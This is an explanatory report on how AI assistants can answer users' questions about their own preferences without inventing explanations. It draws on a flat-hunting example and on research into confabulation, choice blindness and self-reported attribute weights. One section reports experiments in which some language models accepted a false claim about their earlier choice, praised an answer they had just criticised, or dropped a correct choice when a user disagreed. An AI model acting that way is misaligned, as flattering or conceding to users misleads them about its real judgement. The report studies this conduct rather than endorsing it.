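# Answering Users' Questions About Their Own Preferences Without Inventing Explanations

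## What people ask when they ask why they feel or prefer something

People bring questions about themselves to AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, such as why they dread a visit they agreed to or why they like one thing more than another. They may not know the answer even with their whole lives to draw on, and the assistant has only text. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people sometimes give false reasons for what they do. A language model can also produce a plausible reason with almost no effort.

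Published figures cover related questions but don't separately count those about why people feel or prefer something. An Elon University poll of May 2026, which Newsday reported, found that 27% of Americans bring personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots. That category is broad, and the uses in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) range from amusement to discussing feelings and asking for advice on life choices. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a narrower figure, about 6% of sampled conversations, but it covers people asking what they should do, which includes "Should I take this flat?" but not "Why do I want it?"

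Suppose a user looking for a flat has described eight viewings in a chat and rated, out of ten, how much they wanted each flat.

| Viewing | Building | Monthly rent | Commute | Light | Ceilings | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | £1,450 | 35 min | bright | high | 8 |
| 2 | new | £1,300 | 20 min | dark | ordinary | 4 |
| 3 | new | £1,300 | 20 min | dark | ordinary | 5 |
| 4 | old | £1,400 | 40 min | bright | high | 8 |
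| 5 | old | £1,500 | 30 min | dark | ordinary | 5 |
| 6 | new | £1,350 | 25 min | bright | ordinary | 7 |
| 7 | old | £1,450 | 35 min | bright | high | 9 |
| 8 | new | £1,250 | 15 min | dark | ordinary | 4 |

The user then asks, "Why do I keep preferring the old buildings, when the new ones are better on paper?" The new flats do cost £150 a month less on average and are 15 minutes closer to work, but the old ones have an average rating of 7.5 and the new ones 5.

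One possible reply is, "Old buildings represent the safety of your childhood home. Part of you is still looking for a place where someone took care of you, and a new building can't give you that." Another is, "Your marks follow the light more closely than the age of the building. The four bright flats average 8 and the four dark ones 4.5, and three of the bright ones are in old buildings. Eight viewings are too few to be sure, and they don't show why light matters to you. Would you have wanted number 6 more if the building had been old?"

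The childhood reply is the better story, but the user has never mentioned a childhood home. Anyone can check the reply about light line by line against the table, and it contains nothing that isn't there.

### Four questions in one "why"

Part of the difficulty is the word "why." *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which applies findings from the social sciences to explanation, treats why-questions as contrastive: they ask why one thing happened rather than another. The flat-hunter asks explicitly about old rather than new. "You need somewhere to live" is true but doesn't explain the preference, because it applies equally to both. A childhood in an old house could explain it, so the childhood reply has the right form for an answer, but it lacks evidence.

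Even with the contrast fixed, the user may want to know any of four things.

**What pattern do my choices show?** The word "keep" suggests the user is asking this, and an assistant can answer by counting the choices in the notes. The notes also show that the user does not always prefer the old building, since they gave the bright new flat a 7 and the dark old one a 5.

**What exactly do I prefer?** "Old buildings" may be the user's name for something that old buildings often have. Fitting the marks with one number for light and one for age gives light 3 points and age 1. These numbers are attribute weights, which express how much each feature counts in a person's choices. The notes narrow the answer but don't settle it, because all three bright old flats have high ceilings and no other flat does. Ceilings may therefore account for some of the points assigned to light and age. A preference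 also applies to flats the user hasn't seen, so the user can add information missing from the table, for instance by imagining a bright new flat with high ceilings.

**What caused the preference?** The user's notes aren't enough to answer this. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* ranks why-questions as the hardest kind because they require imagining that events had gone differently and working out what would have happened instead. The user may have seen the old flats on Saturday mornings and most of the new ones on winter evenings after work. If so, the timing would explain much of the difference in light, and perhaps in the user's mood, but the table would look exactly as it does now. The user didn't write down when the visits took place, who came along, or what they had seen just before.

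**Do I have good reason for it?** "When the new ones are better on paper" suggests that the user suspects they are being unreasonable. In the notes, "on paper" seems to mean rent and commute, not light, so the comparison may have left out something the user cares about. An assistant can add that £150 a month comes to £1,800 a year. It is for the user to judge whether a bright room is worth that and a longer journey. Learning where the preference came from wouldn't settle this, because someone whose love of light came entirely from a childhood house could still be right to pay for it.

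### Causes, reasons and confabulation

The cause of a preference is what produced it, while a reason is a consideration that the person thinks supports it, and the two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes further between what favours an act, what motivated the person and what explains the act, using Othello as an example. Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates Othello to kill her. His belief that she has been unfaithful explains the killing, but nothing justifies it, since she is innocent.

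Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues against psychologists who ask people why they chose something and then announce the "real reason". Sandis argues that the question is ambiguous, because it could be about the consideration a person acted on or about whatever moved them to give it weight. Upbringing or a past trauma can explain why someone treated something as a reason without being that person's reason. In Sandis's example, a professor marks an essay down for a reference that seems pedestrian, but in another mood would have found the same reference imaginative. The mood explains why the reference looked like a fault, but it was not a consideration the professor weighed.

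So the childhood reply would be a mistake even if the childhood story were true, because it treats a possible background cause as a replacement for the user's own reasons. "I like a bright room" could still be an accurate statement of the user's reason.

People confabulate when they sincerely give an unfounded explanation without knowing they have made it up. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, distinguishes confabulation from similar behaviour using three imaginary shoppers. Each chooses the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says it was the brightest. Sylvia chose it because she believed it was the brightest, so she explains her choice accurately but is mistaken about the stockings. Roberto chose it because of its position but doesn't know this, so he confabulates when he cites its brightness. Swati also chose by position, but she takes the question as a request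 to justify her choice and looks for a reason in its favour.

The flat-hunter could be any of them. If they wanted viewing 7 for its light, but it was only bright because of the time of day, they are like Sylvia, who was right about her own reason but wrong about the facts behind it. If a good lunch led to the 9 and they sincerely credit the windows, they are mistaken about their own reasons, like Roberto. If they tell their partner "it's the light" when they know the attraction is an ex who lives across the street, they are lying.

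Sandis and Bortolotti disagree about how often Roberto's case applies. Sandis thinks people are usually right about the considerations they acted on and ignorant only of what lay behind them. Bortolotti thinks Roberto's case is the most plausible reading of the stocking results, and adds that Swati's answer is faulty too, because in rational decision making the reasons that move people should at least partly match those they think good. On both views, the flat-hunter's "I chose it for the light" may accurately report a reason and still be a poor guide to the cause.

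Bortolotti also defines confabulation by its lack of grounds rather than its falsity, because a person without the relevant evidence can be right by luck. The same standard suits an assistant's replies. Even if the flat-hunter's sister later confirmed the whole childhood story, the assistant would still have given it without evidence.

In writing about AI, "confabulation" often means something else. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), uses it for false content that a system presents with confidence, including output that contradicts the prompt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to a confident wrong answer that no rewording of the question corrects, and finds that about ten rewordings are enough to tell. That test needs a correct answer to compare with. An assistant that described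 viewing 6 as dark would fail a check of this sort, because that contradicts the user's notes. But the childhood reply contradicts nothing in the chat, and nobody has a correct answer to compare it with.

This report covers users' questions about their own minds. Assistants' accounts of themselves are a separate subject, studied in separate experiments. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), for example, found that asking a model about its own behaviour predicted that behaviour no better than asking it about capable AI agents in general.

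### Where an answer can come from

An assistant has three possible sources for an answer to the flat-hunter: the user's own report, the user's behaviour, and general knowledge about people.

The user's report has a claim to special authority because of introspection, which is knowledge of one's own mental states or processes gained without observing one's behaviour as an outsider would. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, describes it as access to one's own mental life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) adds that, in the philosophers' sense, introspection covers only what is happening in the mind now or was happening a moment ago. The user could introspect their delight while standing in the hall of viewing 7, but when they type about it three weeks later, they are remembering it.

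Within that limit, users can reliably report what pleases them and what they think counts in a flat's favour. Even Nisbett and Wilson, as the encyclopedia notes, allowed that people can know their attitudes and present sensations with near certainty. They doubted people's accounts of the causes. If the flat-hunter writes "I love high ceilings because my last flat was a basement", an assistant has little ground to dispute the preference, but the explanation deserves less trust.

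Behaviour can show what a person has not put into words. In the encyclopedia's example, someone might discover a taste for Thai food by noticing that they keep driving across town to get it. The flat-hunter's marks similarly pointed to light as the feature behind "old". But behaviour alone cannot separate features that always come together, as light and high ceilings do in the old flats, or show what produced the pattern. In a chat, the assistant must also rely on the user's account of the behaviour. Here the user chose which eight flats to describe and which features to note, so a feature that nobody wrote down, such as street noise or the smell of the stairwell, cannot appear in the pattern however much it mattered.

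General knowledge about people can suggest possible explanations. Perhaps most flat-hunters will pay for light, and perhaps some look for the houses they grew up in. Both ideas are therefore worth raising, and general knowledge may help in judging which is more likely for a stranger, but it can't show which is true of this user. The reply about childhood is based only on this kind of knowledge.

The three sources are also less independent than they look. One view described in the encyclopedia is that people explain their own choices with the same everyday theories they apply to everyone else. If the flat-hunter does this, "yes, that must be it" may come from the same ideas as the assistant's suggestion, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate witnesses.

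What an assistant retains from these sources goes into its user model, the set of facts and guesses it holds about a user, either in stored notes or implicitly in its processing. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes such a model as a picture of users as they present themselves in the chat, which is narrower than a picture of the person. The model can also mix facts with guesses. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026) describes asking an assistant about a child's rash and being asked whether the child was a patient or a grandchild. The assistant had correctly stored that Blashki has grandchildren. Blashki then imagines an assistant that notices three months of questions about stress and sleep and asks whether the user is all right. Assistants do infer moods and traits from chats, but Blashki points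 out that such inferences remain interpretations, however accurate they are.

An assistant overclaims when it states something about a user's mind with more certainty than the evidence supports. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, distinguishes factual knowledge about oneself, the interpretation of those facts, and the story a person builds about who they are. The childhood reply skips the first two and supplies a story. The other reply could also overclaim, if the assistant dropped the caveat and wrote "what you really want is light" based on eight viewings. An assistant can also claim too little, for example by answering "only you can know what you feel" to someone whose own marks for bright and dark flats differ by three and a half points.

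Anthropic gives an example of an answer that avoids both faults. A user asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. The model answered that the messages were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

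## Experiments in which people gave reasons that were not the causes

If the flat-hunter says "it was the light", nobody can check whether light produced the preference, because nobody controlled how the viewings differed. Psychologists avoid this problem by introducing a difference themselves. They might change the order of goods on a table, see whether people's choices change, and then ask people why they chose as they did. If the order affected their choices and nobody mentions it, the reasons leave out at least one cause.

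### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known experiment of this kind came about partly by accident, when Nisbett and Wilson were trying, without success, to manipulate the smell of clothes on a display. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the ones towards the right. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the shares from a later paper by Wilson and Nisbett: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right, or 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 70 tries. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried look, as if they had misunderstood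 the question or were "dealing with a madman".

Some of these people must have been wrong to deny that position affected their choice, but it is harder to say how many, and the experiment can't show which ones. If position had no effect, about 13 people would have picked each pair, and changing 11 of those choices would produce the actual split. Position may therefore have decided the choice for as few as 11 people, in which case the other 41 were right to deny its influence.

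It is also unclear what the influence was. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers habitually hold off on choosing the first things they see. Later research found that people favored items on the right in some places but not in others. Shoppers in southern Californian supermarkets took more from the middle of the shelf, while Nakajima and colleagues found a preference for the right in Japanese supermarkets and in a university canteen, where diners emptied the right-hand chopstick bin fastest. In an earlier mock-shop experiment, Nakajima put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each person's arms to make them reach with the other. Those using their right hand took 62% of their items from the far right, and those using their left took 63% from the far left. If the hand people used also explains the stocking choices, "position" was only a stand-in for the cause, and the experimenters didn't know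 the full explanation either.

Nisbett and Wilson found a similar gap when they had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name, among other things, a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising a related pair raised the rate of expected answers, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but hardly anyone offered them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. Even these answers were a poor guide to the pairs' actual influence, since for some words nobody reported any, and for others well over twice as many people reported it as the pairs had probably affected.

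"My mother uses Tide" could still be true and relevant. About half the students who said "Tide" after learning the word pair would presumably have said it anyway, and for the rest the mother's detergent and the word pair may both have been necessary. Nisbett and Wilson accept that many of the influences they studied may have been necessary without being sufficient, so people could be right that something else mattered more.

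Nisbett and Wilson (1977) also studied liking a person, which is closer to what users ask assistants about. In *The Halo Effect*, they showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm interview found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. His coldness had made the second group dislike his accent and mannerisms, but they said these traits had made them like him less.

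People also blamed things that had no effect. In one case, a power saw ran in the corridor while people watched a documentary. The noise made no detectable difference to how they rated the film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. People were more accurate about a badly focused picture, which also made no difference. Only 27% said it had lowered a rating.

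These studies don't show how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also admit that their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they thought were irrelevant did affect people.

### From missed influences to shared theories

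To find out where people's wrong answers come from, Nisbett and Wilson turned to people who hadn't taken part in the experiments. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then said how each of these five factors had affected each rating. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would affect their judgment of someone.

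The experimenters averaged the answers and correlated the averages with each other and with the details' actual effects. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
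| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers accurately reported what had shaped their judgments of intelligence, but outsiders who had not read the file were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three judgments, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the actual effects, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same theories about what usually causes what. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there has probably asked themselves why people enjoy parties. On this account, the only private information they needed was whether people they strongly disliked were there. An outsider could have given the same answer, even though the person may feel they are looking inward.

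Nisbett and Wilson think people are sometimes right about their reasons. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them will give the right reason, because the blow was both noticeable and a plausible cause of dislike. People make mistakes when the real cause is easy to miss or seems too trivial. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people look for large causes of large effects. The insomniacs in one study blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their bad nights and overlooked overheated rooms and smoking before bed. Similarly, a longing for a childhood home seems important enough to explain a strong preference for old buildings, while a Saturday-morning viewing slot seems too trivial.

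Nisbett and Wilson also allow that a person may know things an outsider doesn't, such as how they have reacted before, what they were paying attention to and what they intended. This can make the person's explanation better than a stranger's. But the two researchers say the person is drawing on facts about themselves, not observing the mental process that produces a preference.

### What the critics dispute

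In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller disputed both the evidence and the conclusion. They argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

The design of that study limits what the correlations can establish. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the experimenters could measure how the spilled coffee changed the average rating but not how it changed any one reader's rating. If every reader had reported accurately, the average report should have tracked the average effect, so the low correlations suggest that some readers were wrong, though they can't show how many. Each correlation also rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail, so a single unusual detail can change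 it substantially.

People may also have said what the situation seemed to call for. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson's data don't hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest what answer the experimenter expects. This objection applies easily to the documentary study, because the experimenter apologised for the poor viewing conditions before asking whether they had affected the ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concede that expectations could have contributed there, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. It is less clear why a student would be embarrassed to say that "ocean" and "moon" had brought Tide to mind.

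Adair and Spinner also object to the comparison with outsiders, because two people can give the same answer for different reasons. If someone pulls their hand off a hot pan and a person in the next room correctly guesses why, their agreement doesn't show that the first person was guessing too. The agreement about intelligence, where both groups were right, is therefore weak evidence for Nisbett and Wilson. The shared mistakes about liking are better evidence, because readers with direct access to the causes should not have made them.

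The hardest dispute to settle is what counts as a mental "process". Smith and Miller complain that Nisbett and Wilson never define the processes that people supposedly can't report, and state their position in a way no evidence could refute. Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. Most people found one solution, swinging a cord like a pendulum, only after Maier had casually set a cord moving, and fewer than a third mentioned this hint afterwards. One subject, a psychology professor, reported imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the image may have helped him, but they call it an intermediate result rather than the process itself, and they could set aside any other reported step in the same way.

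Nisbett and Wilson's test is whether a person's report is more accurate than an outsider's guess; only then does it show real awareness. That can be checked, but it tests a narrower claim. According to *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), the psychologist Peter White concluded in 1987 that nobody had drawn a valid line between process and content, and that even the tests of the narrower claim had been inconclusive.

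*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, questions whether the stocking experiment was about introspection at all. It argues that sceptics have made two mistakes. First, they expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself. A shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings and settling on a pair without being aware of what drew them to the right. Second, they confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back, which a question asked after the choice invites. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded part of this. They say their studies don't show that people could never be accurate, for instance if someone interrupted them mid-decision and had them attend to their thinking. They claim only that whatever access people have isn't enough for accurate answers seconds or minutes later.

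The philosophical objection greatly weakens the experiment as evidence against introspection, but it doesn't help the flat-hunter, who is asking about causes, and three weeks later. Smith and Miller's advice is more useful here: study under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, instead of whether they have it at all. Later experiments of that kind have found people's reports of their reasons to be quite accurate in many cases.

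### Swapping the chosen face

In the stocking experiment nobody could tell which individuals had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way round this by borrowing a card trick:

1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces. On some trials, each photograph has a card with the other face hidden behind it.
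2. The participant points to the face they find more attractive.
3. The experimenter lays the pictures face down and slides one across the table. On a swap trial this is the hidden card, which shows the rejected face, and the experimenter's sleeve covers the photograph the participant chose.
4. The participant picks up the card and explains why they chose that face.

People show choice blindness when they explain a choice without noticing that its outcome was switched. Each of 120 participants judged 15 pairs of faces. In three pairs, the chosen face was swapped for the other, and participants gave reasons for those three choices and for three ordinary ones. They noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Making the two faces less alike didn't raise the rate. Unlimited time to look did, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants noticed no more than 27% of swaps.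 The overall rate rose to at most 26% when it included participants who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something.

The experimenters expected people to speak with less feeling, detail and confidence when explaining a choice they hadn't made. Three raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference on any of these. People were no more likely to laugh or be lost for words after a swap. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of the explanations. Some of the reasons were plainly false, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman said they had chosen her for her dark hair. Others clearly described the woman originally chosen, as when a participant holding a card that showed a solemn-looking woman praised her smile.

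Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people's ordinary reasons are confabulated too, since they look so much like the reasons given after a swap. But the explanations averaged fewer than 40 characters, which leaves little room for differences, and "nice eyes" could apply to either face. The 2006 study partly answers this objection. The experimenters encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, which raised the average length from 20 words to 97. They compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 of real ones and still found very few differences in wording. A fluent and confident reason is therefore weak evidence that someone is describing what caused their choice. But the resemblance doesn't show that ordinary reasons are false, because a made-up reason can sound like a true one.

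### Did people really fail to notice?

Some participants may have seen the swap and said nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, examined the question again in a computer experiment. They showed 41 people 30 pairs of photographs and asked which picture in each pair had received the higher rating for beauty. On eight trials, the screen then showed the picture the participant had rejected for five seconds before the participant had to explain the choice.

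People objected to 56% of the swaps on the spot. After the experimenters explained the trick and asked which pairs had been involved, the share of swaps that people had either objected to or could now identify rose to 92%. Before hearing the explanation, 30 of the 41 people had already mentioned the changes when asked whether anything about the experiment was special. Their pupils had also widened more at swapped pictures than at unswapped ones, even on trials where they didn't object. These findings suggest that people noticed some swaps at the time without objecting, although they could perhaps have worked out others afterwards. Of the ten people who never objected during the task, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them.

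Those eight weren't confabulating, because they knew they were making up reasons. The results don't prove that the participants in 2005 also knew. A card that seems to come straight from the experimenter's hand is harder to doubt than a picture on a screen, and the newer experiment's eight swaps gave people more chances to become suspicious than the three in 2005. At the first swap in the newer experiment, only 10 of the 41 participants objected. But the difference between the two studies means that 13% is the result of one procedure, not the general rate at which people notice that their choice has been swapped.

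People who miss a change don't necessarily forget what they preferred. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale, and later asked them to explain ratings that the experimenters had shifted by three points. People missed the change about 41% of the time. But when the experimenters told people they had altered some ratings and asked them to recall their original ones, they gave the altered number in only 3% of cases.

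### Swapping the preferred AI answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the swap in a task used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, AI companies pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train a model on their preferences. Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to pick the better answer in 20 pairs written by AI. On half the trials, they then had to explain their choice in writing. In four of these, the page labelled the answer they had rejected "You selected this response as the better one" and didn't show the one they had chosen.

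The 50 participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. Wu used language models to sort the written reasons by which answer they described, then checked the results.

| What the written reason contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit statement that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
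| Details from the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had preferred an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it said that Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and repeated its claim about brightness. Only about a fifth of all the reasons came this clearly from an answer the person had rejected.

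When people missed a swap and their reason could be traced to one of the two answers, 69 reasons came from their real choice and 42 from the displayed answer. Wu takes these 69 as a sign that people had registered the swap without being able to say so. A simpler possibility is that they wrote from memory without rereading the page, and so gave their own reasons for their own choice. The 91% also depends on a strict test for noticing a swap, because a person had to say outright that the answer wasn't theirs. Someone who only criticised the displayed answer counted as having missed the swap. In all, 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the trick in the final questionnaire though they had never objected during the task.

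Wu also tested what happens when the preferences used for training are wrong. Swapping the labels on 16% of the pairs in a small model's training data, and 33% in a larger one's, halved the margin by which the model scored the better answer above the worse. The usual accuracy measure barely fell at first, so a company might not notice the errors. But the experiment with people doesn't show that such errors are common, because participants' clicks were recorded before the swap in that experiment and only their explanations came after it.

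### From swapped faces to everyday preferences

A swap can show that people can defend a choice they never made, but not how often they give reasons that weren't the causes when nothing has been swapped. The choices in these experiments also mattered little to the people making them. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, when chance would give about 50%, so many of the answers were probably close in quality.

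The flat-hunter gave viewing 7 a mark of 9 and viewing 2 a mark of 4, and would surely notice if given the keys to the wrong one. They might not notice a mix-up between viewings 2 and 3, which were both dark new flats with the same rent and commute, marked 4 and 5 respectively. If an assistant misread the notes and asked, "What made you prefer number 2 to number 3?", the user might well come up with a reason, perhaps a nicer kitchen. The answer would sound like any other reason, and the assistant would then have a false preference and an explanation for it in its user model.

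### Fifteen models told they had chosen the other answer

Wu ran a version of the same test on fifteen language models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model picked the better of two answers and gave its reasons. When a model had chosen B, Wu replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same answer as clear and relevant when told it had chosen that one.

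The models had an advantage over the people because they could still read their original choice and reasons in the conversation. When Wu had them give only a letter in the first round, with no reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu infers that some models had been matching the question against their earlier text rather than monitoring their own preferences. Six models did almost perfectly in both conditions, though they could still see the letter they had given.

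In another condition, Wu correctly told the models what they had chosen but added, "I think Response A is much better. I think you should reconsider." Among the thirteen models for which this test ran properly, the median model switched in 91.4% of cases. The models had the right information about their choice, so this isn't choice blindness, and reconsidering a close call can be reasonable. But many of the models that had corrected a calmly stated error about their choice gave up their choice when someone disagreed with it.

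## How accurately people report their own reasons

The stocking and swap experiments were set up to catch people giving false reasons. A fairer test has people choose between options with known features and then say how much each feature influenced them, so that researchers can compare the answers with the choices. This requires a model of what it means for a feature to influence a choice.

### Adding up the attributes

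The usual model is a weighted sum. Each option has a level on every attribute, such as how cheap it is, and the person gives each attribute a weight. Multiplying each weight by its level and adding up the results gives the option's value:

value = (weight 1 × level 1) + (weight 2 × level 2) + (weight 3 × level 3) + …

The model assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher value, and do so more reliably the bigger the gap.

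We can compare the flat-hunter's viewings 7 and 8 by scoring each attribute from 0 for the worst of the eight flats to 1 for the best, which puts pounds and minutes on the same scale. Rents run from £1,250 to £1,500, so viewing 7, at £1,450, scores 0.2 for low rent. We'll assume the user's weights are 0.8 for light, 0.3 for low rent and 0.2 for a short commute.

| Attribute | Weight | Level, viewing 7 | Weight × level | Level, viewing 8 | Weight × level |
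|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Low rent | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Short commute | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.20 |
| **Value** | | | **0.90** | | **0.50** |

Viewing 7 ranks first despite being worse on rent and commute, and it would stay first unless the weight on light fell below 0.4.

People often take shortcuts instead. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested for three common ones in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Some people go by a single attribute, so a flat-hunter who cared only about light would take viewing 7 without looking at the rent. Others decide which attributes matter and count those equally. If light, rent and commute all had a weight of 1, viewing 8 would win by 2 to 1.4. People may also note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much, so a £10 difference in rent counts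 as much as a £200 one.

Researchers studying self-knowledge in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, so they probably misjudged people who used a shortcut and said so. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, the full sum best described only 40% of participants.

A single choice also reveals very little about the weights. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes, but a preference for names early in the alphabet would explain the choice equally well. Estimating each weight requires many choices in which the attributes vary independently.

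### One hundred choices between homes

Morris and colleagues had people make 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table described each pair by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and people had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they chose, but didn't tell them they would have to report it.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices". The researchers fitted the weighted sum and its shortcut versions to each person's choices, then compared the fitted weights with the reported ones. In one study everyone got the same pairs of homes, and in a second each person got a different set. A third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen.

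| Study | People | Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | The same, without people who used one attribute | Reported all three shortcuts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

About half the people in the home studies relied on a single attribute and only had to name it, but excluding these people lowers the averages only slightly. The averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42 when only each person's three most important attributes were counted, so people did not score well just by knowing what they had ignored.

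The result for films is clearly weaker, possibly because films with good plots may also tend to have good dialogue. That would make it harder for anyone, including the researchers, to separate the weight given to plot from the weight given to dialogue.

Specialists had expected much less self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three of them. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting 0.32 on average.

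Because the experimenters set the attributes of each imaginary home, the fitted weights show how those attributes affected people's choices. People's reports were therefore fairly accurate about which attributes had influenced them. They could say that the kitchen had swayed them, but the experimenters didn't ask why they cared about kitchens.

The set-up also made the task easier than choosing a flat in real life, because participants saw nine labelled attributes in a table and were told to watch how they decided. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that many repeated, low-stakes choices may have pushed people towards simple strategies, which are easier to report. They add that people who considered many attributes at once were still substantially accurate.

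### Reporting the method, and rating one's own insight

People were less accurate about their shortcuts than about their weights. They read a description of each shortcut and said how well it matched what they had done. Between 35% and 47% got all three right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The decision scientists predicted 36% on average for the home studies, which was almost exactly the actual result.

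Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the fitting procedure. When Morris and colleagues tested it on simulated choosers whose method they knew, it identified the right shortcuts at least 80% of the time. Real people are probably harder to classify, but an error rate of up to 20% would explain only part of the shortfall. So the flat-hunter's claim about what mattered, "light mattered most", deserves more trust than a claim about method, such as "I weighed everything up carefully".

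Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers couldn't find out why. They gave participants questionnaires about self-reflection and insight, an attention test and a reasoning test, and asked about their experience of choosing homes or films. None of these measures reliably predicted accuracy. Each person's score is a noisy estimate based on nine attributes, so the studies could have missed a weak correlation. But the studies give an assistant no reason to trust a user's explanation more because the user says they know themselves well.

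### People paid to infer someone else's weights

People can report their reasons accurately without introspection. After 100 choices, they could notice that they kept picking the larger home, just as someone watching them could. Morris and colleagues therefore recruited observers and matched each with one of the original choosers. The observers saw the same pairs of options, waited the same seven seconds, learned which option the chooser had taken and clicked on it themselves. They then reported the chooser's weights and shortcuts. Unlike the choosers, they earned a bonus for accuracy.

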